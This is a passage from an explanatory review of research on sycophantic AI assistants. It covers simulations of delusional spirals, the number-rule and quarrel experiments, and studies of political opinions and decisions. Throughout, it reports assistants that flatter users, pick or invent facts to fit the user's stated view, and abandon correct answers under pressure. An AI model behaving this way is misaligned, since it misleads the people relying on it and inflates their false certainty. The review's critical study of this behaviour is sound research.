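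Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. The full range is also a poor guide to the typical result, because a few odd combinations can widen it. Vaccaro warns that a researcher could selectively report three models from different companies that all show anchoring and present them as consistent evidence, although most other combinations would have given a different picture. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to register their models, prompts and analyses before collecting data. Until more of them do, anyone claiming that assistants are anchored "like humans" should at least specify the model, the wording and the type of anchor.

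Even a well-designed test of this kind doesn't show why a model moves towards a user's number. The model may be anchored, treat the number as evidence, or be sycophantic. Researchers could compare how it responds when the same number is presented as the user's guess and as the result of a slot machine. A model that moves only towards the guess isn't anchored in the strict sense, although the user still gets a less independent answer.

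An invented example shows how an irrelevant number could pass from a user to an assistant and back. Lena and Mira each need a new roof and know equally little about prices. Lena has just seen an advertisement for a 5,000-euro kitchen, and Mira one for a 25,000-euro kitchen. Suppose their anchoring index is 0.3, so the 20,000-euro gap between the advertisements puts their first guesses 6,000 euros apart. Each asks the assistant what a roof should cost and includes her guess. Without a guess, the assistant would give the correct price of 14,000 euros, but it moves 40 per cent of the way towards the user's guess. Each woman then settles halfway between her guess and the reply.

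| Step | Lena (€) | Mira (€) | Gap (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the kitchen | 5,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| First guess for the roof | 9,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Assistant's reply | 12,000 | 14,400 | 2,400 |
| Final estimate | 10,500 | 14,700 | 4,200 |
| Final estimate if she had not typed her guess | 11,500 | 14,500 | 3,000 |

The assistant still helps, because the gap between the two women shrinks from 6,000 to 4,200 euros, but it would have shrunk to 3,000 if they had kept their guesses to themselves. Lena also sees a reply only 3,000 euros above her guess instead of 5,000, so she may conclude that she was nearly right. If she asks again and mentions her new figure of 10,500, the assistant will say 12,600 and she will move to 11,550. She then needs two replies to get about as far as one would have taken her if she had not mentioned a guess. The pull of 40 per cent is an assumption,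 and a user's guess may well influence a current assistant less on a question it knows well.

Professionals can create the same problem when they ask for a second opinion. In the trial described in *From Tool to Teammate*, some physicians used a customised version of GPT from the start, while others first worked alone and then pasted in the case along with their answers. Working alone first kept the assistant from anchoring these physicians, but the answers they pasted in could anchor its reply. A physician who pasted in only the case and then compared the reply with her own notes would have two opinions that had not influenced each other.

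## Can agreement mislead a user who reasons correctly?

In the roof example, the assistant's reply reflected part of Lena's guess, and she counted that part as new information. In two models from 2026, a user makes this mistake round after round. She has no wish to be proved right and applies Bayes' rule without error, but she can still become almost certain of something false.

### Examples drawn from the user's hypothesis

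In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths treat a conversation as a series of examples. The user picks a hypothesis in proportion to how strongly she believes it and tells the assistant. The assistant replies with an example, and she updates:

new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief in it × probability of the example if the hypothesis is true

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and she then scales her beliefs so that they add up to 1. The rule is correct if the example comes from the world. An impartial assistant draws its examples from the world regardless of her hypothesis, so her beliefs approach the truth over many rounds. Without her knowing, a sycophantic assistant instead gives her the kind of example she would expect to see if her hypothesis were true.

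Suppose 128 people are undecided about whether a new café is good or bad. They know that three quarters of a good café's reviews are favourable, compared with one quarter of a bad café's, so a favourable review has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three favourable reviews in a row would raise a person's confidence that the café is good from 50 per cent to 75, then 90, then 96 per cent. The café is in fact bad. Half of the group tell the assistant they think it is good, the other half say they think it is bad, and each person gets three reviews. The sycophantic assistant makes up reviews to suit the stated view, so three quarters of the reviews are favourable for the first half of the group and one quarter for the second.

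| Favourable reviews out of three | Final belief that the café is good | People, sycophantic assistant | People, impartial assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 28 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 36 | 18 |
| 1 | 25% | 36 | 54 |
| 0 | 4% | 28 | 54 |

With either assistant, people end up on average 84 per cent sure of the answer they favour. With the impartial assistant, 108 of the 128 people favour the right answer, which is also 84 per cent, so their confidence matches their accuracy. With the sycophantic assistant, only 64 do, which is no better than chance.

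With the sycophantic assistant, the group's average belief that the café is good stays at 50 per cent because the group's own beliefs determine the reviews. The average starts at 50 per cent, so the assistant writes half of the reviews as if the café were good. The group expects this mix, so the reviews give it no reason to change its average belief. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any number of hypotheses and rounds. Each person, however, sees only her own three reviews, which usually favour one conclusion, and she treats them as evidence about the café.

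How much harm this does depends on how sure people are of the truth at the start. If they begin 90 per cent sure, then after many rounds with an assistant that gives them no information, about nine in ten will be nearly certain of the truth and one in ten nearly certain of the falsehood.

### The number task with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants saw 2-4-6, typed a guess about the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. An assistant running on GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, then showed them another sequence. Each participant gave three guesses and ratings in all. The rule was "all three numbers are even".

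| Group | What the assistant showed | Found the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5 |
| Disconfirming | Sequences that fitted the rule but not the guess | 14.1 |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with instructions to make users feel intelligent and correct | 11.8 |
| Confirming | Sequences that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4 |
| Default | Its own choice, without such instructions | 5.9 |

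Between the first and last ratings, confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and by 5.4 in the default group. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and by 56.8 in the random group. People in the default group became slightly more confident in guesses that were wrong 94 per cent of the time. The confirming assistant never had to show a false example, because a sequence such as 8-10-12 matches the guess "even numbers increasing by 2" and also fits the actual rule. This makes the experiment milder than the model, in which the assistant may produce examples that would not occur in reality.

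The results for confidence are much stronger than those for discovery. The most direct test of whether confirmation hinders discovery compares the confirming and disconfirming groups, and their difference of 5.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The default group did 8.2 points worse than the disconfirming group, but this difference is significant only in a one-sided test. Batista and Griffiths also call the default and confirming groups statistically equivalent in discovery, but their test for equivalence allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points, which is larger than the 8.2 points they count as a real effect.

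The abstract emphasizes that people were five times as likely to discover the rule with unbiased examples as with the default model. But the random sequences may have been more informative. The paper's example of a disconfirming sequence, 2-8-14, refutes "increasing by 2" but still fits "increasing by the same amount each time". A random sequence such as 40-6-18 refutes both, along with every other rule that requires increasing numbers. That could explain why the random group did twice as well as the disconfirming group, whose assistant wasn't confirming their guesses either. Some of the fivefold difference probably has the same cause.

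More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. Baffled people may have been the most likely to leave. Drop-out can't explain the whole gap in discovery, though. Even if the same 16.1 per cent also gave no final guess and would all have failed, the random group's discovery rate would still be about 25 per cent.

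It is also unclear whether the default model's answers reflected a tendency to please users. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may have treated a stated guess as a request to check that guess, and so offered examples that fitted it. The agreeable version, which was instructed to flatter, did no worse than the default. An assistant that only follows instructions could therefore mislead users in the same way.

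### Facts chosen to support the user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model an assistant that picks what to report. They wanted to explain reports of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In their example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe, and each round has four steps:

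1. The user states an opinion. If she is 80 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 80 per cent of the time and otherwise voices her doubts.
2. The assistant privately looks at two facts, such as a study that finds no link with autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. Each fact points towards the truth with a probability of 60 per cent.
3. The assistant reports one fact. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it picks whatever most raises the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, and it may invent this. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
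4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the assistant always picks at random and tells the truth.

A **delusional spiral** is a conversation in which the user's belief in the false answer keeps rising. Chandra and colleagues call it catastrophic if that belief reaches 99 per cent at any point. Their simulated conversations last 100 rounds. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, so a user who starts undecided reaches 99 per cent once she has heard 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one.

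The spiral comes from feedback between the user's opinion and the assistant's replies, even though the assistant isn't trying to convince her of either answer. At a sycophancy rate of 80 per cent, the next report favours the false answer with a probability of 48 per cent if she is undecided. That probability rises to 80 per cent if she is 90 per cent convinced of the false answer, and falls to 16 per cent if she is 90 per cent convinced of the true one. Small early differences therefore grow, and the simulated users split into those who quickly learn the truth and those who become sure of the false answer.

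Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10. With an impartial assistant, catastrophic spirals come only from runs of misleading facts, and the settings imply that fewer than 0.8 per cent of users meet one. The share of users who spiralled was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic. It reached 50 per cent when all replies were, because the assistant then gives the user no information about the world and the outcome depends on which opinion the user voices first. Comparison with an assistant that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, separates the effect of agreement from that of falsehood. The random assistant also caused spirals, but fewer at every rate.

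The model keeps the sycophancy rate fixed during a conversation. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the spirals develop faster in an extension by Gallacher that lets the rate change with the user's satisfaction.

### True statements and warnings as remedies

Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies in the model. One restricts the assistant to true facts, as a developer might attempt by making it cite sources. The other warns the user that the assistant may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, then updates her estimate with each reply.

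| | Assistant may invent facts | Assistant reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| User assumes impartiality | Spirals become more common as sycophancy rises, up to 50% | Fewer spirals, but still significantly more than with an impartial assistant from a sycophancy rate of 10% |
| User knows it may be sycophantic | Far fewer spirals; significantly more than with an impartial assistant only at rates of 10 to 50% | Also far fewer, but significantly more than with an impartial assistant from a rate of 20% |

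A truthful assistant can still mislead a user by choosing which facts to present. If the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two facts will support it 64 per cent of the time, whereas a fact picked at random would support it 40 per cent of the time. With the settings above, an assistant that always flatters but never lies would lead roughly 15 per cent of unsuspecting users into a catastrophic spiral, which is well below 50 per cent but about 20 times the rate for an impartial assistant.

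Users who have been warned about sycophancy do best against an assistant that flatters them constantly, because they soon notice that its replies follow their opinions and stop learning from it. They remain unsure of the answer but don't become convinced of a false one. A moderately sycophantic assistant is harder to detect, and one that flatters only by choosing which true facts to present is harder still. That kind of assistant misled warned users more than one that made things up.

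The title's claim about ideal reasoners needs some care, because the large effects, such as the 50 per cent, all require a user who reasons correctly but wrongly takes the assistant to be impartial. A warned user in this model knows how the assistant might behave, and probability theory limits how often she can be badly wrong. If she starts undecided, her chance of ever reaching 99 per cent confidence in the false answer can't exceed 1 in 99 when averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases can be small, but argue that a small increase still matters when a billion people use chatbots.

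### Do users believe the assistant is impartial?

Many users seem to assume that an assistant is impartial. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. When Cheng and colleagues asked people for open comments on their conversations, 7 per cent of those with a sycophantic assistant described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those with a non-sycophantic one. The difference was not significant, so people apparently didn't notice which kind they had. However, more than nine in ten in each group didn't comment on this, so the figures don't show how many assumed the assistant was impartial.

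People may know that chatbots can be sycophantic and still not notice it in their own conversations. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots and mostly did not notice the difference. One participant got a poor result with the more sycophantic version and blamed it on having asked irrelevant questions. Yet when the researchers raised the subject, 12 participants recalled chatbots outside the study that had contradicted themselves in order to agree.

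Other users do discount an assistant's agreement. Praise such as "great question" needn't mislead anyone if everyone knows it is a form of politeness. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT, where some people complained that its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so their posts don't show how common such scepticism is. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest a similar adjustment as one possible reason their participants' choices did not become more extreme.

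In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, an old model, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. They compared four versions of the chat. One had no message above it, and another had a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. The third version added a warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the fourth also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

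Simply stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about agreement lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations. The warnings also lowered people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but these drops were not statistically significant. Neither warning reliably made people more willing to repair the conflict.

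The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the assistant but not how much it influences them. The data support a weaker conclusion, since 0.11 and 0.09 are nearly the same size. The confidence intervals also allow for a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment does show that a banner hardly changes the belief in impartiality on which both models depend, so it doesn't test how people would respond if they were convinced that the assistant was taking their side.

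Being convinced that a chatbot is sycophantic may not protect a user either. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy during their delusions but continued to spiral. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making users feel understood and cared for, and their warnings didn't reduce those feelings. Neither model includes such feelings.

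### From a possible mechanism to real conversations

The models show that a false assumption about how an agreeable assistant picks its evidence is enough for it to mislead someone, even without confirmation bias, wishful thinking or laziness. Batista and Griffiths prove their central result mathematically. Chandra and colleagues base theirs on simulations, although The Decoder headlined its article *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. The article notes that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real people with current chatbots.

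The simulated rates can't fill that gap, partly because the sycophancy rate is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50 to 70 per cent for leading models, citing tests by Fanous and colleagues. But Batista and Griffiths, who cite the same research, report that models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. The lower figure is closer to sycophancy in the strict sense, since it excludes cases where a model corrected a wrong answer. The Pander Scores showed that newer models also differ widely in how much they defer to users about facts.

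For 100 rounds, the simulated user also hears about vaccines only from the assistant. A real user hears from her doctor, relatives and newspapers too, and what they tell her doesn't depend on what she last typed to an assistant. But someone who withdraws from other people loses that protection, so the model fits her better.

Ordinary people often update too little, which can make them better than an ideal reasoner at resisting a sycophantic assistant. The ideal reasoner is therefore not necessarily the upper limit on resistance that Chandra and colleagues take it to be. In the experiments on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards what an advisor said. A stubborn user learns less from a good assistant, but it also takes many more sycophantic replies to make her certain of a falsehood. Researchers need records of such conversations to find out what happens in them,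 such as the chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

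## Do agreeable assistants make people more certain and more extreme?

Simulated users can become certain of a falsehood after 100 rounds of flattery. Experiments with people are much shorter, from a single reply to a brief chat, and researchers find smaller changes. People end up more certain when an assistant agrees with them than when it disagrees. It is harder to say whether they end up more certain than they would have been without the assistant, because some experiments lacked a control group for this comparison.

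### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two (studies 2a and 2b), participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from posts on the Reddit forum. The forum's voters had decided against the poster, but GPT-4o, now an old model, had taken the poster's side. Participants didn't know the voters' verdict. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had supposedly done or agreed with the voters, and then wrote a message to the other person. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

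In the third study, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an assistant that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The endorsing version approved about as often as leading commercial assistants did at the time.

Cheng and colleagues report the differences between groups in points and in per cent, and the approximate averages in this table follow from those figures:

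| Experiment | In the right, after disapproval | In the right, after approval | Rise | Willing to make amends, after disapproval | Willing to make amends, after approval | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, imagined quarrel | 3.3 | 5.3 | 62% | 5.2 | 3.7 | 28% |
| 2b, imagined quarrel | 3.6 | 5.1 | 43% | 4.9 | 3.9 | 21% |
| 3, real quarrel | 4.2 | 5.2 | 25% | 4.9 | 4.4 | 10% |

The 25 per cent effect for real quarrels is about one point on the seven-point scale. People who received approval felt about equally right in all three experiments, with averages between 5.1 and 5.3. The effect was smaller for real quarrels because people conceded less to a disapproving assistant when the quarrel was their own. They may have been defending themselves, but they also knew more about the quarrel than the assistant did, and some had probably behaved well.

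The messages to the other person match the pattern in the ratings. After disapproval, 75 per cent of the writers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after approval. Cheng and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but an apology in a person's own words is at least closer to behaviour than a rating is.

Study 2a also varied the style of the reply, with half of the participants reading a warm, informal version and half a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* (2026) quotes Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers: "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions." If so, making an assistant's tone less warm will not alone reduce its influence on such judgements.

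In study 2b, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less, rated its quality lower and were less inclined to come back for more advice, but the label didn't significantly change how much the reply's approval influenced them. Users who say they don't trust chatbots may therefore still be influenced by their approval.

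The same participants rated how objective their adviser seemed. Approval made participants feel more in the right and more reluctant to make amends, and both effects were stronger among those who saw the adviser as more objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies the harm. The influence could also run the other way, because participants rated the adviser after reading its reply, and people are likely to call a reply objective if it has convinced them.

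### Disapproval as the comparison

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval. None included a group that received a neutral reply or no reply, so they can't show how much of the 25 per cent, if any, was due to approval rather than disapproval.

Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" responses as implicit approval. If an assistant told Nora that her feelings and Paul's were both understandable, she might do the same and become more certain that she was right.

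The experiments also differ in that only the imagined quarrels have a standard of correctness, which is the voters' verdict. Approval left people further from that verdict than disapproval did. Nobody judged the real quarrels independently. An assistant that approves of every user gives no information about who was right, and neither does one that disapproves of every user, so a user who knew the assistant was doing this would ignore it. Study 3 shows that an assistant's verdict influences people, but it can't show which group ended up closer to the truth.

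In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the paper's experiments establish a causal effect but questioned their human baselines. According to the extracts in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent ordinary social life, in which people flatter each other too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

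Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the assistant's role. People expect different amounts of agreement from an editor, an adviser and a neutral outsider, and they often use one assistant as all three. The researchers had chosen strangers with no stake in the quarrel as the baseline because many users see AI as a neutral source. They do not settle whether friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

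This dispute is mainly about how often assistants approve of users compared with how often people do. It hardly affects the experiments on influence, because those compared two kinds of reply, but it does affect the practical conclusion. Labeling the reply as human made no significant difference in study 2b, so a friend who wrote the same flattering reply would probably have done as much harm. Whether Nora should prefer a friend to an assistant therefore depends largely on which one flatters her more, and that is the subject of Meng's objection.

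One test of sycophancy needs no human baseline of this kind. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini judged 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side's account. Without special instructions, it cleared both sides of blame in 24.6 per cent of the conflicts. The figure was 62.7 per cent when the researchers told it to put agreement first, and 19.4 per cent when they told it to put accuracy first. Some of these judgments may be correct, since people can fall out without either doing wrong. But that can't explain the differences between versions, because the conflicts were the same. Nora and Paul could each consult the version told to put agreement first, and both come away feeling vindicated.

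### Political opinions

Political topics allow a better test, because researchers can compare a conversation about an issue with one about something harmless. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. As Hedrih describes the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. There were four groups:

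- One talked about gun control with the default model.
- Another talked with a version whose instructions were to validate the participant's view.
- A third talked with a version whose instructions were to question that view.
- The control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

The outcome of most interest was extremity, which is roughly how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale.

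*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the questioning version lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The two versions therefore differed by about 5 points in extremity, and slightly more than half of that difference came from agreement. If agreement and disagreement contributed equally in Cheng and colleagues' study of real quarrels, agreement alone would have raised people's sense of being right by about half a point out of seven, but nobody has measured this.

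The default model did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. It may still have had an effect, since one much smaller than 2.68 points could easily have gone undetected. But the increase described in the paper's title comes from assistants that the researchers had instructed to agree, and someone discussing gun control with an ordinary assistant hasn't given it that instruction.

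The finding about the default model concerns GPT-4o. The second experiment used GPT-5 and had 1,019 participants; its topics were abortion, immigration and universal health care. The abstract summarises all three experiments but reports effects only for sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, not default ones. It would be a mistake to cite the paper as evidence that default GPT-5 makes people more extreme.

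GPT-4o's effect was mild, even though it readily took the poster's side on the Reddit forum. A possible reason is that developers want a default assistant to stay near the middle on politics, as Altman said of ChatGPT, while few people expect such restraint when they ask about a cancelled weekend. Flattery may also affect decisions less than its critics fear. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments, the default assistant's first replies flattered users in 29 of 30 tasks, but conversations with it did not push people's choices further toward their initial leaning.

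Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots also made participants more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People learn very little about their own intelligence from a short conversation about immigration, so the ratings of a whole group shouldn't rise after one. A single high rating isn't evidence of bias, because that participant may really be more intelligent than average.

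### One-sided facts or validation?

An agreeable assistant can tell users their view is reasonable, and can also give them facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated agreement from facts in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). The agreeing and disagreeing chatbots each came in two versions, one that offered facts and one that didn't.

When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeing one. When the chatbots gave no facts, the researchers found no difference in extremity. The selection of facts apparently changed people's opinions, while their enjoyment depended mainly on validation.

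This result fits Chandra and colleagues' model, in which an assistant that never lies can still mislead users by choosing which facts to report. It also suggests that removing compliments from political replies would make them less enjoyable without making users' views much less extreme, and that adding the strongest facts from the other side would help more. But the result isn't conclusive. Finding a difference with facts and none without them doesn't prove that facts matter more, unless a direct test shows that the two differences differ. Comparing an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one also doesn't show which of them changed people's views.

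As in the simulations, these users' only mistake may be treating the selected facts as a fair sample. A user can check whether the sample was fair by asking the assistant for the best evidence against her view and seeing whether it adds anything she should have heard the first time.

In a personal quarrel, the assistant can still leave things out, even though it knows only what the user has typed and has no new facts about Paul to offer. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Nora's question didn't mention the money Paul had lost, and such a reply wouldn't either. The researchers offer this omission as a possible explanation, but they did not test it by adding the other person's side to an approving reply. The verdict itself could also have an effect, since people who ask whether they were wrong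 usually want an answer.

### Do people notice agreement, and do they prefer it?

People are poor at noticing when an assistant is biased in their favor. Rathje and colleagues gave both the agreeable and the disagreeable chatbots a slant, but participants thought only the disagreeable ones were biased.

Even someone who reasons correctly can form this impression. Suppose Nora is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. She thinks an assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or useless (right half the time). If it agrees with her on one question, the probability that it is good should rise from 50 to 60 per cent, and if it disagrees, the probability should fall to 34 per cent. If it agrees with her on five separate questions, the probability should rise to 88 per cent.

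By this calculation, an assistant that agrees with everyone will look reliable to everyone, especially to people who are confident in their own judgement. Nora's arithmetic is correct, but she has overlooked a third kind of assistant, one that agrees with her whether or not she is right. She could detect this by asking the same question in two separate conversations and implying a different opinion in each, one the opposite of the other.

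Approval also makes people like an assistant more. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than disapproving ones. In studies 2a and 3, participants who received sycophantic replies also trusted the assistant's competence 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to return with similar questions. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose them when given the option.

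These comparisons, too, were between approval and criticism, so the results could mean that people want flattery or just that they dislike being told they are wrong. Naveed and Fain included an ordinary assistant, which helps to separate these explanations. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions about style, and the "objective" one had instructions to put accuracy first, disagree where appropriate and remain respectful. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. Participants discussed stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with up to seven exchanges per topic.

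In a separate test without participants, the researchers measured how often each version still had the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The table shows these scores next to the results of the discussions:

| Version | Right answers after pressure (%) | Discussions after which the opinion was stronger (%) | Discussions after which confidence was lower (%) |
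|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9 | 19.0 | 13.9 |
| Default | 59.6 | 28.3 | 3.6 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7 | 28.0 | 7.0 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7 | 26.4 | 9.7 |

The scores reflect how easily each version gave way, since all four answered 53 to 54 per cent of ordinary exam questions correctly. On five-point scales, users rated the objective version below the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default. Users apparently disliked the objective version more than they enjoyed extra agreement, at least when the default already agreed with them often.

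Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between reliability and ratings the "accuracy-approval gap". But they measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy discussions, which had no answers to mark as correct. No participant rated an assistant for abandoning a correct answer, so the study doesn't show that people prefer inaccurate assistants. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so an objective version that disagreed more tactfully might have been rated higher.

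The evidence on belief change is weaker. Opinions changed after 36 to 39 per cent of discussions in every group, with no significant difference between versions. About 50 people used each version for three discussions each, or about 150 discussions per version. Confidence fell after roughly 21 of these with the objective assistant and 5 with the default. The direct comparison between these two was significant, but the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the default, which is the opposite of what one would expect if more flattery always made people surer.

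Across all groups, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Every participant had a conversation, so the increase could come from talking to the assistant or just from thinking about the topic for longer.

In a second experiment, another 198 people each wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, asked one of the four versions for feedback at least twice, and revised the draft themselves. Users of the objective version added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 6.7 for the mildly sycophantic one. A language model graded the final emails without information about which version had been used, and found no significant difference in quality. The objective version, which users would probably have found less pleasant, was therefore no more useful on these tasks, though the emails may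 have left little room for improvement.

### How preferences could feed back into training

Cheng and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Users are more satisfied when an assistant approves of them, training on that satisfaction makes the assistant more approving, and the company has little reason to intervene because satisfied users come back. The evidence that they come back is limited, because participants had one interaction and then only said how likely they were to return.

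Naveed and Fain's results suggest that this process could level off. Their users rated the default version about as highly as the strongly sycophantic one, so a developer relying on similar ratings would have no reason to make the default more sycophantic, and would be discouraged from moving towards the objective version. An assistant trained on such ratings might then stay about as agreeable as it already was.

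But with only about 50 people per version, a slight preference for extra flattery could have gone unnoticed. A company with millions of ratings could detect it, and training could amplify it, as in the earlier calculation. Raters who compare two replies side by side may also notice differences that people who talk to only one assistant miss.

Asking raters to reward accuracy instead of pleasantness wouldn't fully solve the problem. People who see an agreeing chatbot as unbiased can honestly rate its replies as accurate, especially when they can't check them. Cheng and colleagues propose testing models for sycophancy before release and training them on long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction.

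## When do assistants moderate or correct what users think?

An agreeable assistant can still change a user's mind, because a reply that mostly supports her view may include an objection she had overlooked. To find out how often this happens, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who consulted a default assistant with people who made the same decisions without one.

### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

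In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each worked through ten of 30 tasks. The tasks included dividing $3 between themselves and a stranger, splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, and estimating a tax bill. Most of the choices could affect their pay.

After reading a task, participants indicated which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned to choose immediately, chat first with a default model, or chat first with a version that had one extra instruction, to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both versions ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. A typical chat lasted three minutes, and the assistant replied in about two sentences at a time.

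The main measure is the gap between people with opposite leanings:

polarization = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards generosity send the stranger $2.00 on average and the others send $0.80, a gap of $1.20. After a chat, the averages are $1.85 and $0.95, a gap of $0.90, so the chat reduced polarization by $0.30. To combine results measured in dollars with tax estimates and results in other units, the researchers divided each result by the standard deviation (SD) of choices made without a chat.

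| | Default model | Prompted sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the assistant's arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in choices, people leaning up | −0.11 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Change in choices, people leaning down | +0.10 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Change in the gap between choices | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Change in the gap in confidence | −0.07 SD | +0.12 SD |
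| Change in error, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 SD | −0.10 SD |

The default model offered people 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet they moved away from that leaning. The default model closed about a fifth of the gap, which was 1.03 SD without a chat, and most people still chose roughly as they had intended.

People who chatted with the prompted version made about the same choices as they would have without a chat, but they became surer that the right choice lay on the side they had first favoured. The default model made people less sure of this, though that result is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for differences between people and between tasks. The same adjustment removes most of the prompted version's gain in accuracy but not the default model's.

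The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. It widened noticeably in one task, in which people said what they would pay for coffee (p = 0.054), but chance could easily produce one such result among 30 tasks.

The direction of the overall effect is more certain than its size. Three of the tasks had only two options. If people would all have picked the same option, they can only move towards the other, so anything that makes choices more random narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with ratings of certainty, the overall reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.13 SD, though it was still clearly different from zero.

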